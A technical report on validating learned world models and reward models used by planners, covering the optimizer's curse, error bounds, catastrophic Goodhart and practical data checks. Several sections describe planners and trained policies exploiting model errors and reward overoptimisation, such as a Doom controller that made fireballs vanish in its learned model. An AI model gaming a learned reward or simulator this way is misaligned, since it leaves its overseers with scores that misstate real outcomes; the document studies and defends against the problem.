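# Validating learned world models and reward models when a planner optimises against them

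## Planners, learned models and what validation has to show

A world model is a learned simulator that takes a system's current state and an action and predicts the next state or the next observation, such as a camera image. A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes in place of a human judge or a real measurement. Engineers fit both to recorded behaviour, outcomes or human judgements. They then connect the models to a planner, which is any procedure that searches for actions, policies or responses that a learned model scores highly. (A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation; for a language model, it is the distribution over its responses.) Robotics, game playing and language model training often use this setup because querying a learned model takes far less time and money than running a trial on a real robot or asking a person to judge. Validation tests whether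 the options that score well in the planner's search are also good in reality.

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot system that combines a world model with a planner. A robot arm handles household objects from a bin unattended and logs its camera images and movements. Engineers fit a world model to the log, in this case a network that predicts the next video frames from the current frame and a sequence of movements. A person supplies a goal, such as an image of an apple on a plate, and a planner looks for the movements whose predicted future comes closest to it.

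That system scores plans by distance to the goal. Suppose we add a reward model, and that people have looked at pairs of final images and marked the tidier one in each pair. A common way to fit the reward model to these judgements is to have it give each image a number r, and adjust it until 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))) matches the probability that people prefer image A to image B. The planner then proposes a sequence of movements, the world model predicts the frames that should follow (an imagined rollout), and the reward model scores the last frame. That score is the plan's predicted value. After thousands of proposals, the planner sends the one with the highest score to the arm, and what the arm then achieves is the plan's true value. Ibarz and colleagues listed among the original system's limitations that the planner can exploit inaccuracies in the model and in the reward function.

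### Kinds of planner

The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a batch of action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, keeps the few that the model scores best (the elites), refits the Gaussian to those, and repeats. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses planners from two public releases that run 30 rounds of 300 samples with ten elites, so they score 9,000 sequences for a single plan. After the last round, the robot carries out the mean of the final elites, a sequence that the model has never scored. Often it carries out only the first part, takes a new observation and plans again. A close relative, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), weights the sampled sequences by their predicted value when it refits.

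Gradient descent on actions starts from one sequence instead of a batch. Because the models are neural networks, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted cost. It shifts every action slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. This is efficient when a plan consists of many numbers, but the planner also follows gradients in the model that have no counterpart in the real system.

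Reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts searches for a policy, whereas CEM searches for a single plan. The policy acts repeatedly inside the world model, and the learning algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high predicted reward more likely. Most of this search happens before the policy is run on the real system.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest planner and is used mainly with language models. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest score. It needs no world model, because the response is itself the outcome being scored.

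All of these have a dial for optimisation strength, that is, for how hard they search: more candidates, more iterations, or a policy that may move further from where it started. The usual measure of that last distance is the KL divergence. For a new distribution p and a starting distribution q over responses x, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always gives one response, to which the starting policy gave a probability of one in eight, has moved by log 8, or about 2.1 nats. Best-of-n sampling moves the distribution by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, so 16 samples amount to about 1.8 and 1,000 samples to no more than 5.9.

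KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but whether the models are still accurate there depends on the recorded data. The training range is the set of situations and actions that the data cover well enough, and anything beyond it is out-of-distribution. The boundary can be hard to see. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, describes testing a world model of a two-room maze in a 32-by-32-pixel copy that looked almost the same. In the model's internal representation, frames from the copy lay a median distance of 61 from the nearest training frame, while neighbouring training frames lay 2.4 apart. Planning in the copy did worse than random actions, and Singh found the reason only after three paid training runs.

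Ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions from several models trained on the same task, is often used as a proxy when such a distance can't be measured directly. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of one world model further, each with a different random seed. They put the three sets of predicted costs on a common scale and scored every candidate plan by the mean of its three costs plus their standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation is a form of pessimism because it penalises plans on which the models disagree. Agreement among the copies is weaker evidence than it may appear because, as Lu and colleagues point out, they share data, training objective and starting weights, so their errors are only partly independent.

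### A learned level of Doom

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is an early and much-cited demonstration of what can go wrong. The experiment used a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player must dodge them. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the level. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second, recurrent network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The second network predicted a mixture of Gaussians so that it could represent distinct possibilities, such as the monster firing or not firing.

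The policy, called the controller, was a small linear function with 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm, which is the planner in this report's terms, tuned the controller entirely inside the learned model before it played the real game.

When the model draws the next frame from its mixture, a temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and let each play 100 real games (the figures after ± give the spread):

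| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature the controller survived almost indefinitely in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the game, although the gap between 193 and 210 is small relative to the spreads. With so little randomness, the model never jumped to the part of its mixture in which fireballs form, so the monsters did not shoot, whatever the player did. The controller's high score in the model at this temperature therefore did not come from a clever trick. Nearly every policy would have scored close to 2,100, which left the evolutionary algorithm with nothing to select on.

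In what Ha and Schmidhuber call their initial experiments, for which they give no temperature, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing during some rollouts and made fireballs vanish as they began to form. This is model exploitation in the strict sense, where a planner prefers a plan because the world model is wrong about it. They attribute it to the controller reaching states far from the training data. They add that the controller could read the recurrent network's hidden state, which is rather like playing a game with access to the game engine's memory.

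Added randomness seems to have helped by bringing the fireballs back and by making exploits unreliable. A movement that extinguishes a fireball under one exact prediction fails under many of the others that the model now draws, and the controller has to do well on average over all of them. At a temperature of 1.15, the model had become harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in reality than in training. At 1.30, the added difficulty began to do more harm than good. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a setting to tune, and the table shows that tuning it requires scores from the real game, because scores in the model are highest where the real scores are lowest.

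The Doom model is small and old, but newer world models used to plan in a compressed representation have the same weakness. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) report CEM searches that, when run longer, kept lowering the predicted cost but failed on up to half of the problems they had already solved.

### Three questions of validation

A claim that a learned model "works" can mean that it predicts the recorded data, that it ranks candidate policies correctly by true value, or that the plan it ranks first succeeds when executed. These are separate properties, so each needs its own test.

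Fit to recorded data is the easiest to test, because comparing the model's predictions with a held-out part of the log requires no new trials. Testing the ranking requires a set of policies whose real results are known. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on using world models to evaluate robot policies, mainly measures how well the policies' ranking by success rate in the model correlates with their ranking in the real world. Testing whether the top plan works requires running the planner and then executing the plan it finds.

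A made-up example shows how the three differ. A robot has logged thousands of two-second pushes of a cup, at speeds of up to 10 centimetres per second. The cup slid exactly as far as the arm moved in every push, and the world model has learned that rule. Its error on held-back pushes is almost zero. The target is now 30 centimetres away, and the robot can choose from nine policies that push at whole-number speeds from 2 to 10 centimetres per second and one that pushes at 15. The model predicts that the fastest push will put the cup exactly on the target, so it ranks that policy first. In reality, a cup pushed that fast tips over and rolls out of reach, which is the worst result of the ten. The model still orders 36 of the 45 possible pairs of policies correctly, but the one plan the robot carries out fails. Testing on more held-back pushes from the same log would not have revealed the problem,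 because none of them is fast enough to tip the cup.

The error in the cup example lies outside the training range, but harmful errors can also lie within it. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* using cartpole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole. They started with a world model with which a CEM planner earned a reward of 176. They then altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without worsening the fit to held-out data from the planner's own runs. The reward fell to 98 while the fit slightly improved. The experiment shows that a model can fit even data from the planner's own runs well and still lead to bad plans. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because Lambert and colleagues searched for this one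 deliberately.

Evidence from ordinary training supports the same conclusion. Lambert and colleagues also compared fit with reward across 1,000 cartpole models. They found a visible trend when they measured fit on expert runs, but it broke down when they used data from the whole range of states. Lu and colleagues continued training released world models in 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, and executed every candidate plan in a simulator to find which was best. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only 7. Part of the explanation is that a planner only compares candidates, so removing an error that raises the predicted cost of all of them by the same amount does not change its choice.

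A model can also rank plans usefully and still give the best score to one that fails. Zhang and Li executed all 64 final candidates of a small CEM search on PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a spot in a maze. For one of the released models, at least one candidate reached the goal in 90.3% of episodes, but the candidate with the best score did so in only 56.2%. A random candidate succeeded in 34.0%. The ranking was therefore better than chance, but the planner still passed over many successful plans it had already found.

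A planner can also succeed often when its candidate plans are poorly ranked. With the full search budget and replanning, the same model solved 91.0% of episodes. But when Zhang and Li had it plan only once at that budget, the top-scored final candidate succeeded about as often as a random one (75.7% against 76.9%). The wide search had filled the final round with good plans, and replanning corrected some of the remaining failures. Such a high success rate is evidence about the planner and the model together, under one search budget, and may not carry over to a planner that relies more on the scores.

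In Singh's maze experiments, which compared three models, the one with by far the largest one-step prediction error reached 54% of distant goals, while the two more accurate models reached 12% and 20%. This result comes from one random seed and 50 episodes per model, and the least accurate model also received a different number of past frames from the others, so accuracy may not be the cause. For nearby goals the order was as expected, with the most accurate model ahead at 94%.

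For a reward model, the first of the three tests, fit, measures agreement with held-out human judgements. The second, ranking, checks whether the model's average scores put several language models in the order that people would. The third checks whether people prefer the response that scores highest among n samples, or the one produced by a long run of reinforcement learning. As with a world model, the result holds only for the planner and optimisation strength tested, because a stronger search finds different responses.

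## Why optimisation selects the model's errors

A plan's predicted value is its true value plus the model's error. A planner that looks for the highest predicted value therefore finds both good plans and overrated ones, and the score does not show which are which. This happens even when the model has no systematic bias.

### Selection alone

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for decision analysts who rank projects by estimated value and pick the top one. Suppose three projects are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who picks that project expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. Smith and Winkler call this gap the expected disappointment.

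The planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted value, so that prediction is at least as high as the prediction for the truly best plan. On average, the best plan's predicted value equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen plan's true value. The chosen plan's predicted value is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if there is any chance of picking the wrong plan.

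The curse is weaker when the options clearly differ. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation. The original paper gave a much lower disappointment, 0.22, at a separation of one standard deviation.

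The problem gets worse as the planner compares more candidates, though slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. This average is 0.85 for 3 draws, 2.0 for 30, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

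Companies that run online experiments have the same problem when they use one experiment both to choose a change and to measure its effect. Mudd and colleagues (2025) note that the resulting bias grows with the sampling variability of the measurements. With a learned model, the winning plan's score is likewise not a fair estimate of what the plan will achieve. A fair estimate needs a new measurement whose errors are independent of those in the first, because rerunning the same model only returns the same score.

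### A thousand plans

The curse is worse when the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose 1,000 plans have true values that are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's error has a standard deviation of 1 for the 900 plans that resemble the recorded data, and 3 for the 100 plans that are far from it. The errors average zero in both groups and are unrelated to the true values.

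Predicted values of near plans then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41, and those of far plans √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16. By the formula above, the best of 900 draws lies about 3.21 standard deviations up and the best of 100 about 2.50, so the highest prediction is about 4.5 among the near plans and 7.9 among the far ones. How much of a prediction is real depends on the share of its variance that comes from true value:

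expected true value = predicted value × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

The fraction is 1/2 for near plans and 1/10 for far ones, so the best near plan is worth about 2.3 and the best far plan about 0.8. But the far plan has the higher prediction in about 997 of 1,000 repetitions, so the planner picks it.

A stronger search does not help much. In the next table, the share of far plans stays at a tenth, and only the number of plans the planner scores changes.

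| Plans scored | Predicted value of the winner | True value of the winner | True value of the top-scored near plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

As the number of plans rises from 10 to 1,000, the winner's predicted value triples, but its true value drops slightly because the winner is more often a far plan than a near one. The winner is still better than a random plan, which is worth 0 on average, but the search misses most of the value it could have gained. Measured curves for real reward models can be worse, as "Reward models under stronger optimisation" describes.

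Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which treats each estimate as evidence and shrinks it towards what was plausible beforehand. In the example, this halves the near predictions and divides the far ones by ten, so the near plan now has the higher estimate, 2.3 against 0.8. The correction requires knowing that the error is three times as large far from the data, which is difficult because there are few or no outcomes there to measure it against. The uncertainty penalties in "Keeping plans where the model is reliable" are attempts to estimate this error.

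The example also understates the problem in one respect, because it fixes the share of far plans at a tenth, whereas most planners produce their own candidates. About nine of the ten highest-scoring plans in the pool of 1,000 are far plans, so a CEM planner that kept ten elites would centre its next round mostly on far plans. Gradient descent on actions also tends to move towards them. The result is distribution shift, in which engineers fit and test the model on one distribution of situations and actions and the planner then uses it on another. The average error on held-out recorded data describes only the first distribution.

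### Errors that compound over steps

A world model adds a further source of error because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the effect of these errors. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The total discounted reward therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). This is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

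Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward for a single step. Let ε_T be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, adding up the differences over all possible next states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original lemma as follows, where V is a policy's true value and V̂ its predicted value:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

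Each reward error counts only once, so the total effect of these errors grows in proportion to the horizon. An error about the next state can also spoil the prediction at every later step, so the total effect of these errors grows with roughly the square of the horizon.

The original bound is too gloomy at long horizons because it lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the imagined and real distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ remains after t steps. With 1% of the probability misplaced per step (ε_T = 0.02), at least 90% is left after 10 steps and 37% after 100. This leads to a bound that cannot be improved:

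|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly and misplaces that same 1%. At a horizon of 10, the value error is at most 0.83 out of a possible 10 (the original lemma gives 0.9). At a horizon of 100, it can reach 50 out of 100 (the original lemma gives 99). Lobel and Parr prove that this worst case can occur in a system with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives none. The real system never changes state, but the model predicts a small probability at each step of moving from the rewarding state to the other.

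These bounds apply to a single policy run in the model and in reality. Planning can double the loss, because the model may underestimate the best policy by up to the bound and overestimate the policy the planner chooses by up to the same amount. In the example, the planner's policy could fall short of the best one by up to 1.7 at a horizon of 10, and by up to 99.5 at a horizon of 100, which is almost no guarantee.

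The condition on ε_T is demanding because the 1% limit has to hold for every action in every state. Recorded data can show only the weaker result that the error averages 1% over logged situations. In the cup example, the world model had almost no error on the logged pushes, but its largest error over all possible pushes was close to the maximum because it predicted with certainty a result that did not happen. A good held-out score therefore does not give a guarantee about a plan under the lemma unless something else keeps the plan inside the training range.

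### Heavy-tailed reward error

The simulation lemma also assumes that reward errors stay below a fixed bound ε_R. A reward model's errors may have no useful bound, in which case the frequency of very large errors matters.

To guard against reward error, language model training usually maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to responses on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine when this works. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed.

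They prove that if the scores of the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that score within that limit. They construct such a policy by making a few extremely high-scoring responses slightly more common. For example, suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting policy. A policy that instead produces responses scoring above a million, once in 100,000 times, achieves the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, that increase would require at least 112 nats.

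A second theorem shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero. So if the error makes the scores heavy-tailed but the true reward is light-tailed, the extra score comes with almost no extra true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It can also happen without a KL penalty. If a user accepts only responses that score above a threshold, and the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to that of an unselected response.

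If the true reward is unbounded and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, the true reward rises without limit as β shrinks. The 1,000-plan example has errors of this kind, which is why the winner's true value was rising again at 10,000 plans.

Independence matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution, the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and there is no error otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But a response can score above 6 either by truly being worth more than 6, which happens about once in a billion times, or by being mediocre and lucky, which happens about once in 800. Nearly everything above the threshold is mediocre, and raising the threshold further never brings the average true reward above 1.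 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It works out at 1, the top of the noisy band, but their point stands.)

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were heavy-tailed. An adversarial search for high-scoring strings found one that beat the chat model's average by only 1.9 points. The string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results don't look like catastrophic Goodhart. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors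 are light-tailed.

Light tails alone do not explain why other experiments have found reward overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are dependent, so that responses with large positive errors also tend to be bad. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the models in those experiments might have had heavier tails than the open models.

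Capping the score would rule out the catastrophic case but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. The theorem is also about which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL divergence both grow during training.

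### Reversed rankings

An overestimate does harm only if it changes which plan wins, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by order. Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its predicted value. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The paper's main theorem is that a world model is exploitable on every policy set that contains an open subset, unless the model gives every policy the same value or ranks all the policies in their true order. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy together with all the policies that differ from it by sufficiently small changes in action probabilities. This condition applies at least loosely to a neural network policy trained by gradient steps, since small adjustments to the policy are always available.

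Most of the proof compares how the true and predicted values change as the policy changes. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. Raising the first improves the policy's true value at a rate of 1, and raising the second has no effect. The model estimates these rates as 0.99 and 0.14. Lowering the first probability by 0.001 and raising the second by 0.01 increases the predicted value by about 0.0004 but reduces the true value by 0.001, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair. Such a pair exists wherever the true and predicted values have different directions of steepest improvement. If these directions coincide at every policy in the open subset, the proof instead uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. Two such functions cannot agree in direction on one region and disagree elsewhere, so the model ranks all policies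 correctly, which is one of the excluded cases.

The result still holds when the planner is restricted to sensible policies, whether these are the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable value or the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

Skalse and colleagues proved a similar theorem for reward functions in 2022. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies has opposite rankings under them, and they showed that, on the same kind of large policy set, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless it is trivial or equivalent. Their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward function. A policy's value isn't linear in a world model's transition probabilities, so the proof does not carry over to world models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* avoids this problem by working directly with value functions, however they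 were produced, and recovers the earlier theorem as a special case.

The parallel between reward models and world models does not hold for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that for nearly any finite set, each reward function has a non-trivial partner that ranks some policies differently without reversing any pair, for example by scoring two of them as equal. (The newer paper adds a small condition that their statement had left out.) World models have no such guarantee. The counterexample has two states, with one rewarded action in each, and three policies: one always picks the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. Every possible world model ranks these three correctly, so none gives an imperfect ranking or allows exploitation. A short list of clearly different policies can therefore be safe even with a poor model, but the newer paper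 leaves the general conditions for this as an open question.

### The safe horizon

The reversal in the slope example was tiny, and few engineers would care about it. The paper therefore also defines a graded version. A world model is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies is reversed by more than ε on both sides: reality prefers the first by more than ε, and the model prefers the second by more than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any one step, which is half of ε_T in the simulation lemma. With rewards between 0 and 1, such reversals are impossible as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

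H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

The derivation uses Lobel and Parr's bound. If both preferences exceed ε, the model's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. The reversal therefore cannot happen at a horizon where no policy's value can be off by more than ε. H is the horizon at which the bound equals ε.

If a model misplaces at most 1% of the probability per step (δ = 0.01) and an engineer tolerates reversals of up to 1 (ε = 1), then (1 − ε)² is zero, 4ε/δ is 400, and H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. The bound for h steps and perfect reward predictions, h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), confirms this, since it equals 11 − 11/1.1 = 1 when h = 11. The maximum total reward over those 11 steps is 11, so the engineer tolerates a reversal of up to one eleventh of the maximum.

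The safe planning horizon grows slowly as the model improves. Cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon only from 11 to 101 steps. A simpler rule in the paper, that the horizon should stay below √(ε/δ), gives 10 and 100 steps for the same two cases.

Beyond the safe horizon, the formula cannot rule out a large reversal, but it doesn't predict one either. The paper compares the bound with actual reversals for small three-state models at a horizon of 10. One model with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, against a bound of about 8.8. Another with a smaller error, δ = 0.64, had a largest reversal of 4.35, against a bound of about 8.5. A further model with δ = 0.14 ranked every policy in the comparison correctly, although the bound allowed a reversal of up to 5.6. In these few constructed cases, the size of the error did not reliably indicate the size of the reversal.

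The exploitability theorem has a similar limit. It shows that a reversed pair exists, but not how large the reversal is, how common such pairs are, or whether a planner would find one. A model whose only reversals amount to a thousandth of a point is exploitable in the same sense as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model, in which the controller learned to make fireballs vanish.

Both theorems also assume finitely many states and actions. The paper leaves continuous systems and partially observed systems to future work, and most robots are both. Extending the theorems to continuous systems would also require a different measure of error. If a model predicts with certainty that a cup will stop at one point and it stops a millimetre away, δ is 1 because the model put all its probability on the wrong state. The formula then gives a safe horizon of 1 + ε, or two steps at a tolerance of 1, even though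 the prediction is good enough for almost any task.

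## Checking a world model against recorded data

In the cup example, the world model had almost no error on held-out pushes, yet the plan it ranked first failed. Recorded data can be used to check much more than average error, and these checks take little effort because they need no physical trials. The order of the checks below matters because when a model fails an early one, its results on later ones are usually impossible to interpret.

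### Splitting the log

Suppose a robot logs its state ten times a second and an engineer holds out a random tenth of those moments for testing. For 99% of the held-out moments, the training data includes the moment just before or just after, so the model can score well by interpolating. Holding out whole runs prevents this. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) uses a stricter version to test how well a diagnostic predicts a world model's errors. It leaves out one group of trajectories at a time, in 16 rounds.

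Runs held out at random still share their dates, places and recording policy with the training data. A split by time trains the model on logs up to some date and tests it on later ones. This shows whether the model still predicts well after a gripper wears, a camera is recalibrated or a new batch of cups arrives. A random split would mix examples of these changes into the training data. The gap between the training and test logs should be about as long as the model will be in use before the next retraining.

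A split by site holds out all the data from one kitchen, robot or city. It tests whether what the model has learned about how cups slide, for example, also holds on a table it hasn't seen. Five sites give only five independent results, even if each contributes thousands of pushes, so the worst site deserves as much attention as the average.

A split by policy holds out all the data that one policy recorded. It comes closest to what a planner will do, since the planner is itself a new policy. When Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on a planner's own runs, the models' error over the full range of states soon grew as training went on. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, tried something similar with a simulated two-legged walker, using data from one task to plan for another. They compared ensembles of deterministic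 networks with ensembles of stochastic ones, which predict a normal distribution over the next state. The table gives average rewards out of 1,000:

| Training data | Model | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Deterministic | 898 | 854 | 395 |
| Standing | Stochastic | 690 | 426 | 141 |
| Walking | Deterministic | 931 | 869 | 504 |
| Walking | Stochastic | 783 | 750 | 301 |
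| Running | Deterministic | 865 | 840 | 465 |
| Running | Stochastic | 669 | 328 | 158 |
| (true simulator) | – | 968 | 921 | 590 |

When the data came from standing instead of walking, the deterministic model's score on walking barely dropped, while the stochastic model's fell from 750 to 426. A random split of the walking data could not have revealed this difference.

Engineers who compare fifty models on the same held-out runs and keep the best have also optimised against those runs, so the optimizer's curse applies again. They should therefore set aside part of the log and not use it until they have chosen a model.

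### One step, then many

To measure one-step error, an engineer gives the model a recorded state and action and compares its prediction with the next recorded state. Lutter and colleagues divide each quantity's error by that quantity's variance in the data, because velocities are usually about ten times larger than positions and velocity errors would otherwise dominate the result. Singh compares the model's error with that of a baseline that predicts no movement, which is hard to beat when frames are close together in time.

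For multi-step error, the model starts from a recorded state s₀ and then receives only its own predictions, together with the recorded actions:

ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₀), ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₁), and so on up to ŝₕ, which the engineer compares with the recorded sₕ.

The number of steps h should reach the planning horizon, because the planner will use the model that far ahead.

How the error grows with h is a clue to its cause. If the cup model overestimates movement by 1 millimetre every tenth of a second, its prediction is 2 centimetres off after a two-second push. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel, leaving it about 4.5 millimetres off. In an unstable system, such as a falling pole, even a small error can grow by a constant factor at every step.

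Models with different time steps should be compared over the same duration. When Lutter and colleagues varied the time step, the error over half a second was lowest for steps between 1/100 and 1/40 of a second. With longer steps the model has to predict larger changes, and with shorter ones it has to use its own predictions as input more often.

### Stated uncertainty

When several outcomes are possible, a model can assign the right probabilities and still fail to predict the recorded outcome. Many world models therefore predict a distribution over outcomes. Such a model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

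The usual test of a predicted position is to count how often the recorded value falls inside the model's 90% interval. Over 1,000 independent predictions the count should be about 900, give or take 10, so a count of 850 means the model is overconfident. Successive moments in a run are not independent, so the real margin is wider. The width of the intervals also matters, because a model that always predicts the overall spread of the data is calibrated but useless for planning.

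An overall count can hide poor coverage in the cases that matter. If nine-tenths of the recorded pushes are slow, a model whose intervals contain 95% of the slow outcomes and 45% of the fast ones still covers 90% overall. Separate counts by speed, contact and number of steps ahead would show the problem. Contact should be counted separately because behaviour changes abruptly there. In Lutter and colleagues' experiments, ensemble disagreement rose when a robot finger touched the object it was spinning and when the walker's feet touched the floor. This is encouraging, but it does not measure calibration.

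Intervals calibrated on a log can also fail once a planner selects among plans. Suppose the candidates are all equally good, their errors are independent, and each plan's 90% interval contains its true value nine times out of ten. For the plan with the highest prediction, the interval contains the true value only 86% of the time with three candidates and 21% with 30. Shrinking the predictions first, as in Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, would avoid this if the correction were exact.

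### Shuffled actions

A model can predict a log well without using the actions. Suppose a driver always brakes at red lights. A model trained on the driver's log can predict the slowdown from the light alone, and it may still predict a stop when a planner proposes to accelerate. All the planner's candidate actions then receive similar scores.

To test for this, the engineer keeps the recorded starting states, swaps the action sequences between runs and measures the multi-step error again. If the error hardly rises, either the model's predictions barely depend on the actions or the actions make little difference over that time. Running the test over the full planning horizon helps to distinguish these cases, because many actions have almost no effect within a hundredth of a second. Swapping whole sequences is better than swapping single actions, because mixing single actions produces jerky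 movements that no policy would make, and these raise the error for a different reason.

*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* applies the same idea to its own diagnostic, by comparing it with controls that destroy the action information. ("World models under longer planning" covers what action shuffling and coverage revealed in MMBench2.)

A rise in error when the logged actions are shuffled shows that the model uses the actions, but the model may still have cause and effect backwards. If drivers in the log brake mainly when a pedestrian steps out, a model could learn that braking makes pedestrians appear. Shuffling the actions would then increase its error, as it would for a correct model.

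### Coverage

The last check on the model itself measures how far the planner is likely to take it from the training data. The engineer runs the planner in the model from recorded starting states, without executing anything, and collects every state-action pair along the imagined rollouts. The engineer then measures the distance from each pair to the nearest training pair, and does the same for held-out recorded pairs as a comparison. If 95% of the held-out pairs lie within some distance of the training data but only half of the planner's pairs do, the held-out error describes only half of the pairs the planner visits. Repeating the check with more candidates and iterations shows whether a stronger search moves further from the training data.

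The recorded data has to cover combinations of states and actions. A log might contain cups in every position and arm speeds of up to 15 centimetres per second, but with every fast movement made in free air. Separate charts of position and speed would look full, even though the log has no examples of the arm hitting a cup fast enough to tip it. Counting the grid cells that contain data soon becomes impractical, because ten divisions in each of six dimensions make a million cells. Engineers therefore more often measure the distance to recorded examples, although the result depends on how they scale each quantity.

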